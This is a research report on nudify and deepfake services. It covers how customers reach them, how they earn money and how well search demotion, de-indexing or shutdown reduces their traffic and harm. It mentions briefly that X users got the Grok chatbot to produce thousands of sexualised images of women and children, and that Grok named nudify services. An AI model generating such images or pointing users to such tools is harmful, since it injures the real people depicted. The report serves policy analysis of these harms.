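# Reducing reach or removing: what works against AI-enabled harm services

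## What the services are, and what reduction and removal mean

An AI-enabled harm service is a website, app or chat bot whose main use is to let customers harm other people with artificial intelligence. Researchers have best documented nudify services, which turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Deepfake hosting sites publish such images and videos. Synthetic intimate imagery is AI-made or AI-altered sexual images of real people that someone makes or shares without their consent. Most of the people in it are women and girls. Search engines, advertising systems, app stores, social platforms and governments all have some power over these services. Reduction means making a service harder to find or use while it keeps running, and removal means making it unavailable.

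Suppose a man wants a tool that will undress a colleague in a photo. If he uses a search engine, Google, Microsoft (for Bing) or Yahoo could rank nudify sites lower, show him a warning or leave the sites out of the results. He might instead see an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, where Meta decides which ads run, or follow a link from a YouTube video or a post on X. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (Indicator, 2025) reports that X was taking money from one popular nudify service in exchange for a blue badge. Apple and Google choose which apps their phone app stores carry, and Telegram can delete bots that do the same job inside its messaging app.

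More companies are involved at the site itself, most of them invisible to him. He may sign in with his Google account. Santiago Lakatos, who led a 2025 review of 85 nudify sites for the publication Indicator, found Google's sign-on at 53 of them. The page probably reaches him through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research charity, examined 181 nudify sites in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) and found that 104 used Cloudflare and that Namecheap had registered 65 of the domain names. Visa, Mastercard or PayPal may handle the payment, and a court or regulator could order his internet provider to block the page. The institute says it has no evidence that the payment and infrastructure firms know what these customers do. Google appears at least four times on this route (search, YouTube, the app store and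 the sign-in button), and each time a different team with a different rulebook would have to act.

### What customers buy, and who earns from it

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examine the product most closely, in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. In July 2024 they went through 20 popular nudify sites screen by screen, from the landing page to account deletion. They uploaded no photos, for ethical reasons, so their results describe what the sites advertise, not how well the tools work. Eighteen of the 20 advertised automatic undressing, nine offered to place the person in a sexual act, and 19 explicitly targeted images of women. Fourteen asked users at some point to confirm that they were adults. Ten mentioned that the user needs the consent of the person in the photo, three of them only in the terms of service, but none checked whether the user had it.

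Before such sites existed, making a convincing fake took skill or money. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, reports an average price of $0.64 at the nudify sites, against $87.50 for a video commissioned by a customer on MrDeepFakes, then the best-known hosting site. This compares mostly still images with video, so it somewhat overstates the difference in price. But nudify sites also take less effort to use, since a customer needs only one photo and no technical knowledge.

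The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that services typically offer one to five free images to attract users, then sell credits at $0.10 to $0.50 per image or a subscription at $9.99 to $19.99 a month. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Matthew Patane's report for the analysis company Graphika, describes sites that call their credits "gems" or "desires". Cutting off payment does not directly stop services from offering free images.

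Payments are harder to trace than they appear at checkout. When the institute traced payments at 28 of the busier sites, it found card options that settled in cryptocurrency, and at least four sites that took Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that users buy through Apple or Google. A card logo is weak evidence of whether the card company has any relationship with a site, because an automated scan picks up the logo either way.

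Affiliates bring in many of the customers. An affiliate is an outsider who posts a link with a personal tracking code, and the operator pays them a share of what customers spend after arriving through it. One programme offers up to 40 percent, according to the institute, and Gibson and colleagues saw shares as high as 50 percent. At 40 percent, a $19.99 subscription earns the affiliate about $8. One large service claims $2.6 million in affiliate earnings, a figure Patane could not verify.

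Paid promotion of these services shows up in forum posts. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities about sexual AI content and found links to 54 commercial nudify apps. Of those posts and comments, 3,683 named one of the apps. Promotion, recognisable from app names and referral links, was the only behaviour the researchers could identify consistently across the six communities. Affiliates also work outside forums. Patane found promotional documents planted on dozens of university and government websites, apparently because search engines trust those addresses. If a search engine demotes one page, affiliates still have a financial reason to write another.

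Operators also sell to other operators. Five of the 20 sites in the 2024 walkthrough offered access to their image generator through a programming interface, which lets a buyer open a new nudify site under another name. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined its 28 sites closely, it found at least 12 groups of sites with a common operator. A count of domains therefore overstates the number of businesses, and closing one domain may have little effect on its owner.

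MrDeepFakes, a hosting site that closed in May 2025, combined a video library, a technical forum and a marketplace where buyers commissioned fakes. It accepted only celebrities as targets. The free request boards on 4chan, an anonymous forum, have no such rule. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 sexual fakes on one of these boards over 41 days and estimated that 55.8 percent showed people who were not celebrities. That share is approximate because the software that sorted celebrities from others was right in 88 of 100 test cases.

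### Where the class ends

Gibson and colleagues compare nudify sites to malware-as-a-service, the trade in ready-made hacking tools, because both let people without expertise do harm at scale. By that reasoning, chatbots sold for writing scam messages and voice-cloning services sold for impersonation belong to the same class. However, most of the evidence on traffic concerns sexual deepfakes, and it may not fully apply to fraud, because a professional fraudster will probably put up with more inconvenience than someone who is curious about a nudify site.

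General-purpose tools fall outside the class even when they do the same damage. In late December 2025, users of X got Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and children. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) points out that earlier research had concentrated on dedicated tools and communities, so less is known about abuse inside a public social platform. Grok also has many lawful uses, and hiding or removing it would hinder them. Hiding a nudify site hinders almost no legitimate use, which is why the class is defined by a tool's main use.

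Estimates of the market's size depend heavily on which services researchers count. The watchdog Tech Transparency Project counted apps that can undress someone in a photo, and its report *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) lists 135 of them, with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Indicator estimated the economy of dedicated undressing sites at a little over $36 million. The larger figure very likely includes a lot of ordinary photo editing, so it is not a good measure of demand for fake nudes.

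### The technologies around a service

The companies on the colleague's route fit into a larger map. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a paper first posted in February 2026, drew on more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind synthetic intimate imagery into 11 categories with five roles:

- **Creation:** training datasets, generative AI models, and the interfaces (sites, apps, chatbots) through which people use the models.
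- **Distribution:** the channels that carry the images, from social platforms to hosting sites.
- **Discovery:** forums where people learn to make deepfakes, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- **Infrastructure:** developer platforms that host code and models, and critical service providers such as cloud hosts, domain name services and sign-in systems.
- **Payment:** card companies, payment apps and cryptocurrency processors.

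A nudify site is an interface that relies on services and tools nearly all owned by others, which gives outsiders leverage. MrDeepFakes went offline after a critical service provider, which the site did not name, permanently ended its service. This dependence also explains why acting at a single point often achieves less than hoped. When X limited Grok's image tool in replies to paying subscribers in January 2026, journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and app. After Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people in 2025, users put more than 5,000 of them on the rival platform Hugging Face. Researchers use the term displacement for users or operators moving to another service, domain or route after a measure.

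Ding and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about the links between categories. For instance, nudify sites rarely disclose which model they run, and nobody has traced how a ban at a model host affects the apps downstream. The map is useful for finding places to act, but it doesn't rank them.

### From demotion to shutdown

Forty-seven American state attorneys general wrote to the large search companies in 2025, asking them to steer users away from deepfake tools and show warnings. They also wrote to the payment companies, asking them to find the sellers and cut them off. The first request was largely for reduction and the second for removal.

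Reduction leaves a service or post in place but makes it less visible or harder to reach. Removal makes a service, app, listing or post unavailable at the point where the action is taken. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) similarly distinguishes cutting exposure, through search demotion or deterrent messages, from pressing hosts, registrars and delivery networks to withdraw service. In practice, the measures range from mild to severe.

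| Measure | Who acts | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion | Search engine or social feed | The link ranks lower | The listing and the site |
| Ad ban | Advertising system | Paid links disappear | Search results, unpaid posts, the site |
| Warning | Search engine, platform or site | The user meets a message first | Everything, after one more click |
| Age check | The site, usually under a legal duty | The user must prove his age | Full service for adults |
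| De-indexing | Search engine | The page leaves the results | The site, for anyone with the address |
| App removal | App store | No new downloads from the store | Installed copies and websites |
| National blocking | Internet providers, under an order | The site stops loading in one country | The site everywhere else |
| Shutdown | Operator, host, registrar or court | The site stops loading for everyone | The operator, the customers and any sister sites |

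Warnings and age checks add friction, meaning an extra step between the user and the service. A paywall does too, though on nudify sites the operators usually add it themselves.

The rows are ordered by how much becomes unavailable, not by expected effect. An age check that visitors cannot click past might reduce a site's business more than de-indexing would if most of its customers already know the address.

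Whether an action counts as removal or reduction also depends on whose position one takes. De-indexing removes a page from a search engine's results, but the site itself only loses reach. An ad ban removes the advertisement and reduces the reach of the service behind it. Tech Transparency Project testers, using accounts for a fictional 13-year-old, found that nudify apps still worked on their phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their stores. Patane found sites that bought Facebook advertisements while their code asked search engines not to index them, so de-indexing would not affect them. A company can truthfully report that it removed a service that a researcher truthfully reports was reachable the whole time. Reports of removal therefore need to specify where the service was removed from, such as Google's results, the App Store or the web.

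### Four things a measure can change

Studies of these measures count different things, and their results are easy to confuse. Visibility is how prominently a service appears in search results, feeds or app stores. Visits are arrivals at the service. Harmful acts are making, sharing or threatening to share an image, and harm to victims is the effect of those acts on the people pictured.

Visibility is the easiest to measure, but the result depends on the test. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both big app stores for common nudify terms and found numerous apps. In June the same terms returned none, yet the institute reported in October that its test accounts could still reach 135 apps. The stores had evidently acted on the obvious words, which is some progress, but an empty result shows only that those words no longer work.

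Visits are a poor measure of how many images people make. Ten of the 20 sites in the 2024 walkthrough let people look around without an account, so some visitors leave without making an image, while others make dozens in one sitting. Requests are no better a measure. The institute counted over 33,000 posts in February 2026 asking Grok to alter the appearance of women, and over 15,000 in March, although Grok had by then apparently stopped complying. On 4chan, Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for generated images, of which 62 received an image in reply.

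Harm does not closely track visits to the services. In January 2024, one post of fake images of Taylor Swift drew 45 million views within 17 hours, but a single picture shared with thirty people in a school group chat can also do lasting damage. Ding and colleagues list psychological, physical, financial and reputational injuries, as well as a chilling effect in which women withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let students take their photos out of the yearbook. The chilling effect reaches people who have never been nudified, and it could persist even if visits to the services halved. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue deliberately did not try to quantify harm, and most research on traffic doesn't either.

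A fall in one of the four does not necessarily cause a fall in the next. If demotion mainly turns away the idly curious, visits could drop sharply while the number of images hardly changes, because determined users find another way in. But many people who make a first fake may have been only idly curious until they saw a link, in which case demotion would prevent visits that would have led to fakes.

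## How users reach the services, and how much each route could cut

How much a measure reduces visits to a nudify site depends on the traffic channel, the route by which visitors arrive: direct, search, a link on another site, a social platform or an advertisement. A change to search results, for example, affects only people who reach the site through search, not customers who have bookmarked it.

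The Institute for Strategic Dialogue provides the fullest breakdown by channel. It studied 181 nudify sites using Similarweb, a commercial service that estimates website traffic. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the sites drew about 40.1 million unique visitors a month, including over 9 million at the largest site. The number of people is probably smaller, since someone who visits several sites is likely to be counted once for each. The breakdown by channel covers 161 million visits to the ten most visited sites from December 2025 to February 2026.

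| Channel | What it covers | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Typed addresses, bookmarks, links that hide their origin | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Organic search | Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Referrals | Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social | Links on social platforms | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display ads | Banners from advertising networks | 4.4 million | 2.7% |
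| Email | Links opened in web-based email | 10,396 | under 0.01% |
| Paid search | Search advertisements | 1,406 | under 0.001% |

Direct visits make up just over half of visits to nudify sites, a smaller share than for the web as a whole, so they aren't evidence of unusually loyal users. eMarketer's *Organic search and social hold their ground in driving web traffic* (2026) gives worldwide figures from another measurement firm, Sensor Tower, for the first quarter of 2026: 63.8 percent direct, 17.1 percent organic search and 15.9 percent social. The two firms may define channels differently, so small gaps mean little, but nudify sites seem to get rather more of their visits from search than the average site and far fewer from social platforms. Their search share is close to the 23 percent that Indicator reported in May 2024 for one leading nudify site, where about 1 million of 4.4 million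 monthly visits came from unpaid search.

Mainstream platforms sent most of the social visits.

| Platform | Visits | Share of social visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.82 million | 31.5% | 1.1% |
| X | 1.3 million | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| Reddit | 691,000 | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| Facebook | 464,000 | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| Instagram | 391,000 | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Telegram | 247,800 | 4.3% | 0.2% |
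| WhatsApp | 108,600 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Discord | 47,335 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| VK | 14,583 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| TikTok | 3,812 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| All others | about 700,000 | 12% | 0.4% |

YouTube sent 40 percent more visits than X, even though the institute's keyword sample had 20,753 posts on the subject from X and 2,127 from YouTube. Patane traced a network of about 45,000 apparently automated X accounts that had promoted one service more than 74,000 times in eleven months. The busiest accounts got almost no engagement.

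Deepfake hosting sites depend on search much more heavily than nudify services do. Digitalt Ansvar's *Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* (2025), a Danish analysis whose title means "less visible, still searchable", reports that search engines supplied between 43 and 83 percent of visits to such sites in September 2025. That range is probably too high for hosting sites in general, because Digitalt Ansvar took its sites from its own audit of search rankings, where a site that gets its visitors from links in private chats would seldom appear. But even the low end is well above 25 percent. The difference makes sense because someone who wants a fake of a particular celebrity can search for her name, whereas a nudify customer with unspent credits has a reason to return to the same site.

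### What closing one route removes at once

Three numbers determine the immediate effect of a measure on visits:

> share of visits lost = channel share × cut in that channel × (1 − share that comes by another route)

Suppose every search engine dropped the ten sites and nobody found another way in. The channel share is 0.25, the cut is 1 and the share that comes by another route is 0, so the sites lose 25 percent of their visits, or about 40 million in three months. Ending all display advertising removes at most 2.7 percent, and ending every visit from a social platform at most 3.6 percent. The same arithmetic works for a country. About 3.1 million of the 161 million visits seemed to come from the United Kingdom, so a perfect British block would cut the sites' worldwide traffic by about 2 percent. (Virtual private networks, which disguise a visitor's location, make any national figure rough.)

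Real measures fall short of these ceilings. If we assume, for illustration, that demotion halves the clicks from search and that 40 percent of the people it turns away come by another route, a service with a 25 percent search share would lose 7.5 percent of its visits (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6). A hosting site with an 83 percent search share would lose about 25 percent.

When a search engine hides a nudify site, how many people reach it another way probably depends on what they typed. Most people who search for the site by name would still get there. People who type a general phrase will click on whatever results remain, so hiding one site does little to stop them unless the search engine hides the others too.

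Traffic data also classify each visit only by the last step before the site. The institute found that articles promoting nudify apps ranked among the top results on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and one of the sites carrying them was otherwise about crochet. If someone finds such an article through a search and clicks through to an app, the visit counts as a referral. Patane describes similar indirect routes. Some YouTube videos sent viewers to coupon sites for discount codes, and someone, probably affiliates, had a chatbot write promotional articles that appeared in Google's results as shared conversations. Part of the 16.1 percent of visits from referrals therefore starts at a search engine. Search engines that hid the articles as well as the sites could remove somewhere between 25 and 41 percent of visits.

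Closing two routes together may reduce visitors by more than the sum of closing each alone, because each closure leaves fewer alternatives. If 40 percent of the visitors who used a closed channel find another way in, closing search cuts visitors by 15 percent and closing referrals cuts them by a little under 10 percent. If only 20 percent can find another way when both close at once, visitors fall by 33 percent.

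### Why the effect grows over time

Even if search, referrals, social platforms and advertisements all stopped sending visitors, the 52.5 percent who come directly would remain. These visitors first found the site somewhere, perhaps in a search result or a friend's message. A measure that keeps people from discovering the site doesn't affect current direct visitors at first, but it prevents new ones.

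A simple model captures this:

> users next month = retained users + new users

A service has U users this month, a share ρ of users return the next month, and N new users arrive each month. Next month it will have ρU + N users, and if ρ and N stay constant, the total settles at N / (1 − ρ).

In an illustrative case, a site has 1,000,000 users a month, and for simplicity every direct visitor is a returning user and everyone else is new. On the institute's channel shares, 525,000 users return each month (so ρ is 0.525) and 475,000 are new, of whom 250,000 come through search. If search engines drop the site and none of the people who would have come through search find another route, 525,000 people return the next month and 225,000 new ones arrive. The total is 750,000, which matches the 25 percent loss from the formula. The month after, only 52.5 percent of those 750,000 return, or about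 394,000, and another 225,000 new users bring the total to about 619,000. The decline continues until the site levels off at about 474,000 users, a loss of 53 percent.

The long-run loss equals the immediate loss divided by (1 − ρ), which makes it slightly more than twice as large here. On the same assumptions, the ceiling for display advertising rises from 2.7 to 5.7 percent.

Removal fits the same model. Suppose a host shuts the site down, 60 percent of its returning users move to a rival, and 80 percent of the people who would have discovered it discover a rival instead. The next month, 315,000 old users and 380,000 new ones are using rivals, 695,000 in all. Another 380,000 newcomers arrive every month after that, so the total climbs towards 800,000.

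| Users still active (thousands) | De-indexing, nobody reroutes | De-indexing, 40% reroute | Shutdown, partial migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Month 1 | 750 | 850 | 695 |
| Month 2 | 619 | 771 | 745 |
| Month 3 | 550 | 730 | 771 |
| Month 6 | 485 | 691 | 796 |
| Long run | 474 | 684 | 800 |

With these numbers, shutting the site down cuts more in the first two months than de-indexing with 40 percent rerouting, but less from the third month on. The share of old customers who migrate affects only the early months. The long-run result depends on how many would-be newcomers find a substitute, and the shutdown comes out ahead permanently if fewer than about 68 percent of them do.

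There is some reason to expect a high figure when only one site closes. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found that new services name defunct ones in their advertisements to catch people still looking for them. Publicity can also bring newcomers. After the British MP Maria Miller called for a ban on one app in August 2021, Google searches for it and similar products jumped. Closing several large sites together with their sister sites would leave newcomers fewer places to go, and the model would show a large and lasting fall.

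The retention rate is the weakest assumption in the example. If only 20 percent of users return, the long-run reduction from de-indexing with no rerouting is 31 percent, not 53. Low retention is plausible because many people may use up their free images and never come back. Retention could also rise after a measure, since the people who get past it are probably the most motivated, and that would make the effect smaller. But some new users arrive because a friend showed them the site, so the number of new users should fall as the user base shrinks, which would make the effect larger.

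### How far to trust the traffic figures

The institute, Digitalt Ansvar and Indicator's 2024 report all rely on Similarweb, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Similarweb combines analytics shared by site owners, browsing data from devices running its consumer products, data from partners such as internet providers, and information from public web pages. Its models then estimate the rest. Nudify operators have little reason to share their analytics, so the estimates for their sites presumably depend on the other sources.

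Similarweb tells customers in its accuracy guidance to expect its figures to match the trend in a site's own count, but not the exact numbers. It displays no data for a site whose latest month falls below 5,000 visits, and it had none for 21 of the institute's 181 sites. These gaps could bias any before-and-after study of a shutdown. If one large site closes and its customers move to twenty new domains with 4,000 visits each, the data will omit those 80,000 visits and overstate the drop in use.

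According to Similarweb's *Marketing Channels*, the company revised its channel classification in April 2026, recalculated 37 months of history and added separate channels for affiliates, paid social links and AI chatbots. The institute's table has none of the new channels, so it probably reflects the older method. Comparing its winter figures with newly downloaded data could make the revision look like a change in how people reach the sites.

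"Direct" is the least reliable category because it includes every visit that arrives without a referrer, the record of which page sent the visitor. Visits from links in messaging apps often lack one. SparkToro's *Dark Social Falsely Attributes Significant Percentages of Web Traffic as Direct* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 visits through 11 social networks. Google Analytics labelled every visit from TikTok, Slack, Discord, Mastodon and WhatsApp as direct. The experiment did not involve Similarweb, but missing referrers are a problem for any tool that relies on them. The institute's figure of 3,812 visits from TikTok therefore looks suspiciously low, given that its researchers found numerous TikTok videos promoting nudify tools. Some viewers may also have read a tool's name in a video and typed it in.

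*Dark social*, a two-year study of five ordinary websites, estimated that such hidden sharing made up almost one-fifth of traffic. If the same held for the ten nudify sites, some 32 million visits over the three months would have come from private messages and social platforms, more than five times the number in the social row. That would raise the upper limit on the traffic social platforms could cut, although moderators don't see links in private chats. It would also mean that many "direct" visitors are new, so true retention would be below the 52.5 percent in the example.

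No single row measures advertising. Similarweb's *Display Advertising Traffic* explains that the display category excludes advertisements bought directly from a website, which count as referrals. The social row presumably includes visits from Facebook and Instagram advertisements, but its 855,000 visits from those platforms combine paid and unpaid traffic. Patane also found Facebook advertisements that led to harmless-looking domains, which then forwarded visitors to the real service. This forwarding may completely hide where the visits came from.

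Advertising probably matters much more to small services than to the ten largest. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* describes the typical advertiser as a smaller site or app with tens of thousands of visits or downloads a month. An advertising ban could stop a new service from finding customers without visibly changing traffic to the largest ones.

None of these figures include Telegram bots or phone apps, because the channel data cover only the web. The institute found at least 36 nudify bots on Telegram, and people can use them without visiting a website.

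### Whether traffic is growing

Indicator (2025) counted more than 10 million visits to ten of the top nudify sites in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Visits to the world's 1,000 biggest websites rose 1.8 percent in the year from November 2024, according to Similarweb data cited in Axios' *Web rot rising* (2026). The nudify sites grew slightly faster, but estimation error could explain the difference. Traffic to them was roughly flat in a year when several services closed. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* had already described the sector in July 2025 as adapting to shutdowns.

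Traffic to individual services changed much more. One brand's main domain received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. In spring 2024, a single address of the same brand received 4.4 million visits a month. It is hard to tell whether the brand lost customers after 2024 or spread them over more addresses.

Counts by different researchers do not show a trend, because their lists of sites differ in length and in what they include. The institute cites a 2023 Graphika investigation that found 24 million unique visitors in one month at 34 providers. Puglielli and Craanen counted 20.7 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The institute's 2026 figure of 40.1 million unique visitors covers 181 sites.

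The institute's ten largest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month last winter, roughly five times the total for Indicator's ten in October 2025. Growth on that scale within a few months is implausible. More likely, the institute also counted face-swap sites and general image and video editors, which people can misuse for undressing but which many visit for other purposes. If those sites are among its top ten, the 25 percent search share partly reflects people looking for ordinary photo editing. The dedicated nudify site that Indicator examined in 2024 had almost the same search share, which is some reassurance that the figure holds for nudify sites, but it is only one site.

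## Search results: demotion against de-indexing

Search engines can cut off more visits to nudify and deepfake sites than any social platform or advertising network.

A search engine uses a program called a crawler to follow links and collect web pages, then stores a copy of each page in a database called an index. When someone types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them. Demotion lowers a page's ranking, but people can still find it by scrolling far enough or typing a specific enough query. De-indexing removes the page from the index, so no query brings it up.

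Demotion has to outweigh the factors that normally lift a page. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, puts relevance first, meaning how closely a page matches what the user wants, followed by the site's quality and credibility, and then whether users click on the result and stay there. A nudify site has little credibility, but it is highly relevant to a search for a nudify tool, and its customers click on it. Microsoft also says that it gives users with a clear intent the results they want, even from less credible sources. Its extra ranking interventions protect people who showed no intent to find harmful material. That policy keeps nudify sites away from a student looking for photo software, but it does little to stop someone who searches for a nudify tool.

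Some removals fall between demotion and de-indexing. When a victim asks Google to remove a page with a sexual image of her, Google may grant a full removal, which takes the page out of all its results, or a partial removal, which hides it only from searches that include her name. After a partial removal, a fake of a teacher could disappear from searches for her but still turn up in searches for the site. Both kinds of removal apply to particular pages. Campaigners want entire nudify sites de-indexed, which is a much bigger step.

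### Google's changes of May and July 2024

On 14 May 2024 a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was lowering deepfake pornography sites in its rankings. Victims and campaigners had lobbied for months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Moves Deepfake Porn Sites Lower in Its Search Rankings* (2024), which described Google search as the sites' main source of traffic. On 31 July, Google product manager Higham's *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* (2024) announced changes to both removal and ranking.

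When a victim gets a fake removed from search results, Google now looks for duplicates of the image and removes them, and tries to filter explicit results from similar searches about her. It also began to rank news articles and other non-explicit pages higher when someone searches for fakes of a named person. Higham wrote that the year's updates had cut exposure to explicit image results on such searches by over 70 percent. That is a large effect, but Higham did not explain how Google measured exposure. The figure also covers only searches that include a person's name, which people use to find existing fakes rather than tools for making them.

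The other ranking change applies to whole sites. If Google has removed many of a site's pages for showing fake explicit imagery, it now treats this as a sign of low quality and ranks the site's remaining pages lower. Google had used the same idea against film and music piracy. It began counting valid copyright notices against a site's ranking in 2012, and in October 2014 it made that demotion more aggressive and legal sources more prominent, as the Technology Policy Institute's *Google, Search Ranking, and the Fight Against Piracy* describes.

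Copyright owners, however, send notices in bulk. Google handled more than 68 million in January 2016 alone, covering nearly 75,000 domains. Victims of synthetic intimate imagery mostly have to find each page themselves and report its address. Both big search engines have made this easier. Bing removes confirmed links worldwide, according to Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024), and Google introduced a simpler request process in February 2026 (Wong, *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*, 2026). More requests should lead to more demotion of the sites that host the images.

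In June 2025 Google also loosened the wording of the rule, changing the trigger from a "high" volume of removals to a "significant" one, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Removal-Based Demotion Systems Changes Threshold* (2025) reported. Google attaches no number to either word, and in its guide to ranking systems it still says only that it "may" demote sites for such removals.

This signal largely misses nudify services, as Indicator pointed out within days of the July announcement. A nudify site gives the image to the customer and typically publishes nothing, so a victim has no page to report and usually no way to know which tool made the image. Without reports, Google removes no pages and the site keeps its rank. Indicator wrote that nudify and face-swap sites were getting millions of visits from search at the time, and that Google was not yet ready to act against them in search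 results.

### The first drop in search traffic

The earliest evidence of an effect comes from the spring of 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's figures, which are based on Similarweb estimates of desktop visits from search engines in the United States. In the first ten days of May, search visits to MrDeepFakes were 21 percent below their average for the previous six months, and those to the second-largest deepfake site were down 25 percent.

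These figures include every search engine, and Google handles an estimated 80 to 90 percent of queries. If the other engines changed nothing, Google's referrals fell by somewhat more than 21 percent. The effect on total visits was smaller because unpaid search accounted for 60 percent of MrDeepFakes' traffic in June 2024, according to Indicator. A 21 percent drop in search visits would therefore reduce total visits by about 13 percent, or less if some users reached the site another way.

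It is hard to say how much of the drop Google caused. There is no control group, such as pornography sites that Google had left alone, so a general dip in early May would look the same. Ten days is short, and an average over six months can hide a decline that had already begun. The data also omit phones. Still, the drop started in April, the two sites fell by similar amounts, and Google said it was demoting them at that time, so demotion is the most likely explanation for much of the drop.

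Semrush, which tracks search rankings, showed MrDeepFakes' visibility in Google down 11 percent between April and May. By 1 August the fall looked closer to 40 percent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* (2024). Nobody published matching traffic figures for the summer, so it is unclear whether visits also fell.

### What people find when they search

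Digitalt Ansvar ran the only audit that covers both before and after Google's changes. On 1 February 2024 and 10 October 2025, its researchers typed the same general phrase for sexual deepfakes into Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They read the descriptions of the first 100 results and counted those that advertised synthetic intimate imagery or a tool for making it.

| Engine | February 2024 | October 2025 |
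|---|---|---|
| Bing | 92 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DuckDuckGo | 65 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Google | 26 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

On Google the number rose, but the results appeared considerably further down the list, as one would expect from a company that demotes sites without de-indexing them. Since few people look past the first page or so, Google's users probably saw less of this material in 2025 than in 2024 despite the higher count. They could still find it, though, as seven of the ten dedicated sites from the first audit appeared again in the second.

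Bing and DuckDuckGo seem to have done much better, as Digitalt Ansvar concludes. But the two are probably not independent, because DuckDuckGo takes many of its links from Bing. MrDeepFakes also closed between the audits, which would have cleared some results from every engine. The researchers did not open the pages, so they would have missed any site with a harmless-looking description. They also did not measure whether visits fell.

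A count of the first 100 results also can't distinguish demotion from de-indexing, since it leaves out a page in 101st place as well as one removed from the index. Other tests suggest that Bing had not de-indexed the tools. In November 2025 the British children's charity Internet Matters searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for nudify tools using three phrases. *A year on* (Lai, 2025) reports how many first-page results, excluding advertisements, led directly to such a tool.

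| Phrase | Google | Bing | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most familiar name for the tools | None | None | None |
| A common alternative | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| A rarer synonym | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 7 |

All three engines returned articles about nudify tools for the most familiar name, but almost nothing except the tools themselves for the rarer synonym. Bing therefore still had plenty of nudify sites in its index. The Danish researchers most likely found none there a month earlier because of the phrase they used. The charity searched with broadband parental controls on and the engines' own filters on a middle setting, so a household without filters might well have seen more.

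Small changes in the wording of a search can greatly change the results. Puglielli and Craanen tested three terms for a report published in October 2025, and a nudify tool was Bing's top result for each. For one term, every Bing result led to a tool, while Internet Matters found only two such results for a phrase that differed by a single word. Bing may have changed its ranking between the tests, but it is equally possible that its safeguards covered one wording and not the other.

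The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found routes to nudify apps on the first page of all three engines in 2026. When it put a similar request to six chatbots, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, all six refused to list the apps. Google and Microsoft therefore withheld in their chatbots what they provided in their search engines. One request per chatbot is a limited test, and Patane saw Grok name and link to nudify services when users of X asked it which app had made an image. But the refusals suggest that both companies can recognise what the user is after.

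### An experiment with film piracy

None of these audits measured what people did after a search engine changed its results. The best controlled evidence on that comes from a 2019 study of film piracy, *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, in which Sivan, Smith and Telang built their own search engine and randomly varied the results.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited a representative panel of American adults. Participants picked a film they wanted to see from a list of 50, received a $20 prepaid card and used the custom search engine to find a copy online. They could keep the film and any money left over. After trying the search engine, they could also go straight to a site they already knew. A control group saw the results of a major search engine unchanged. For a second group, the researchers replaced every pirate link on the first page with a legal seller and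 put legal sellers in the top three places on each later page. Other pirate links remained from the second page on, so this was a strong demotion, not de-indexing. For a third group, they moved pirate links up instead.

The second experiment repeated this with people aged 18 to 25 who were at college or had spent at least two years there. It also tested milder versions that changed only the top three results on the first page.

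| Participants | Search results | Number | Pirated the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Unchanged | 60 | 20% |
| General public | Pirate links demoted, strong | 71 | 6% |
| General public | Pirate links promoted, strong | 65 | 43% |
| Students | Unchanged | 42 | 38% |
| Students | Pirate links demoted, mild | 49 | 24% |
| Students | Pirate links demoted, strong | 48 | 8% |
| Students | Pirate links promoted, mild | 44 | 52% |
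| Students | Pirate links promoted, strong | 51 | 61% |

Strong demotion cut piracy by 72 percent in the general public and 78 percent among students. Mild demotion cut it by 36 percent, though this was only weakly significant. De-indexing could have added little to strong demotion, because only 6 and 8 percent of participants in the two groups still pirated.

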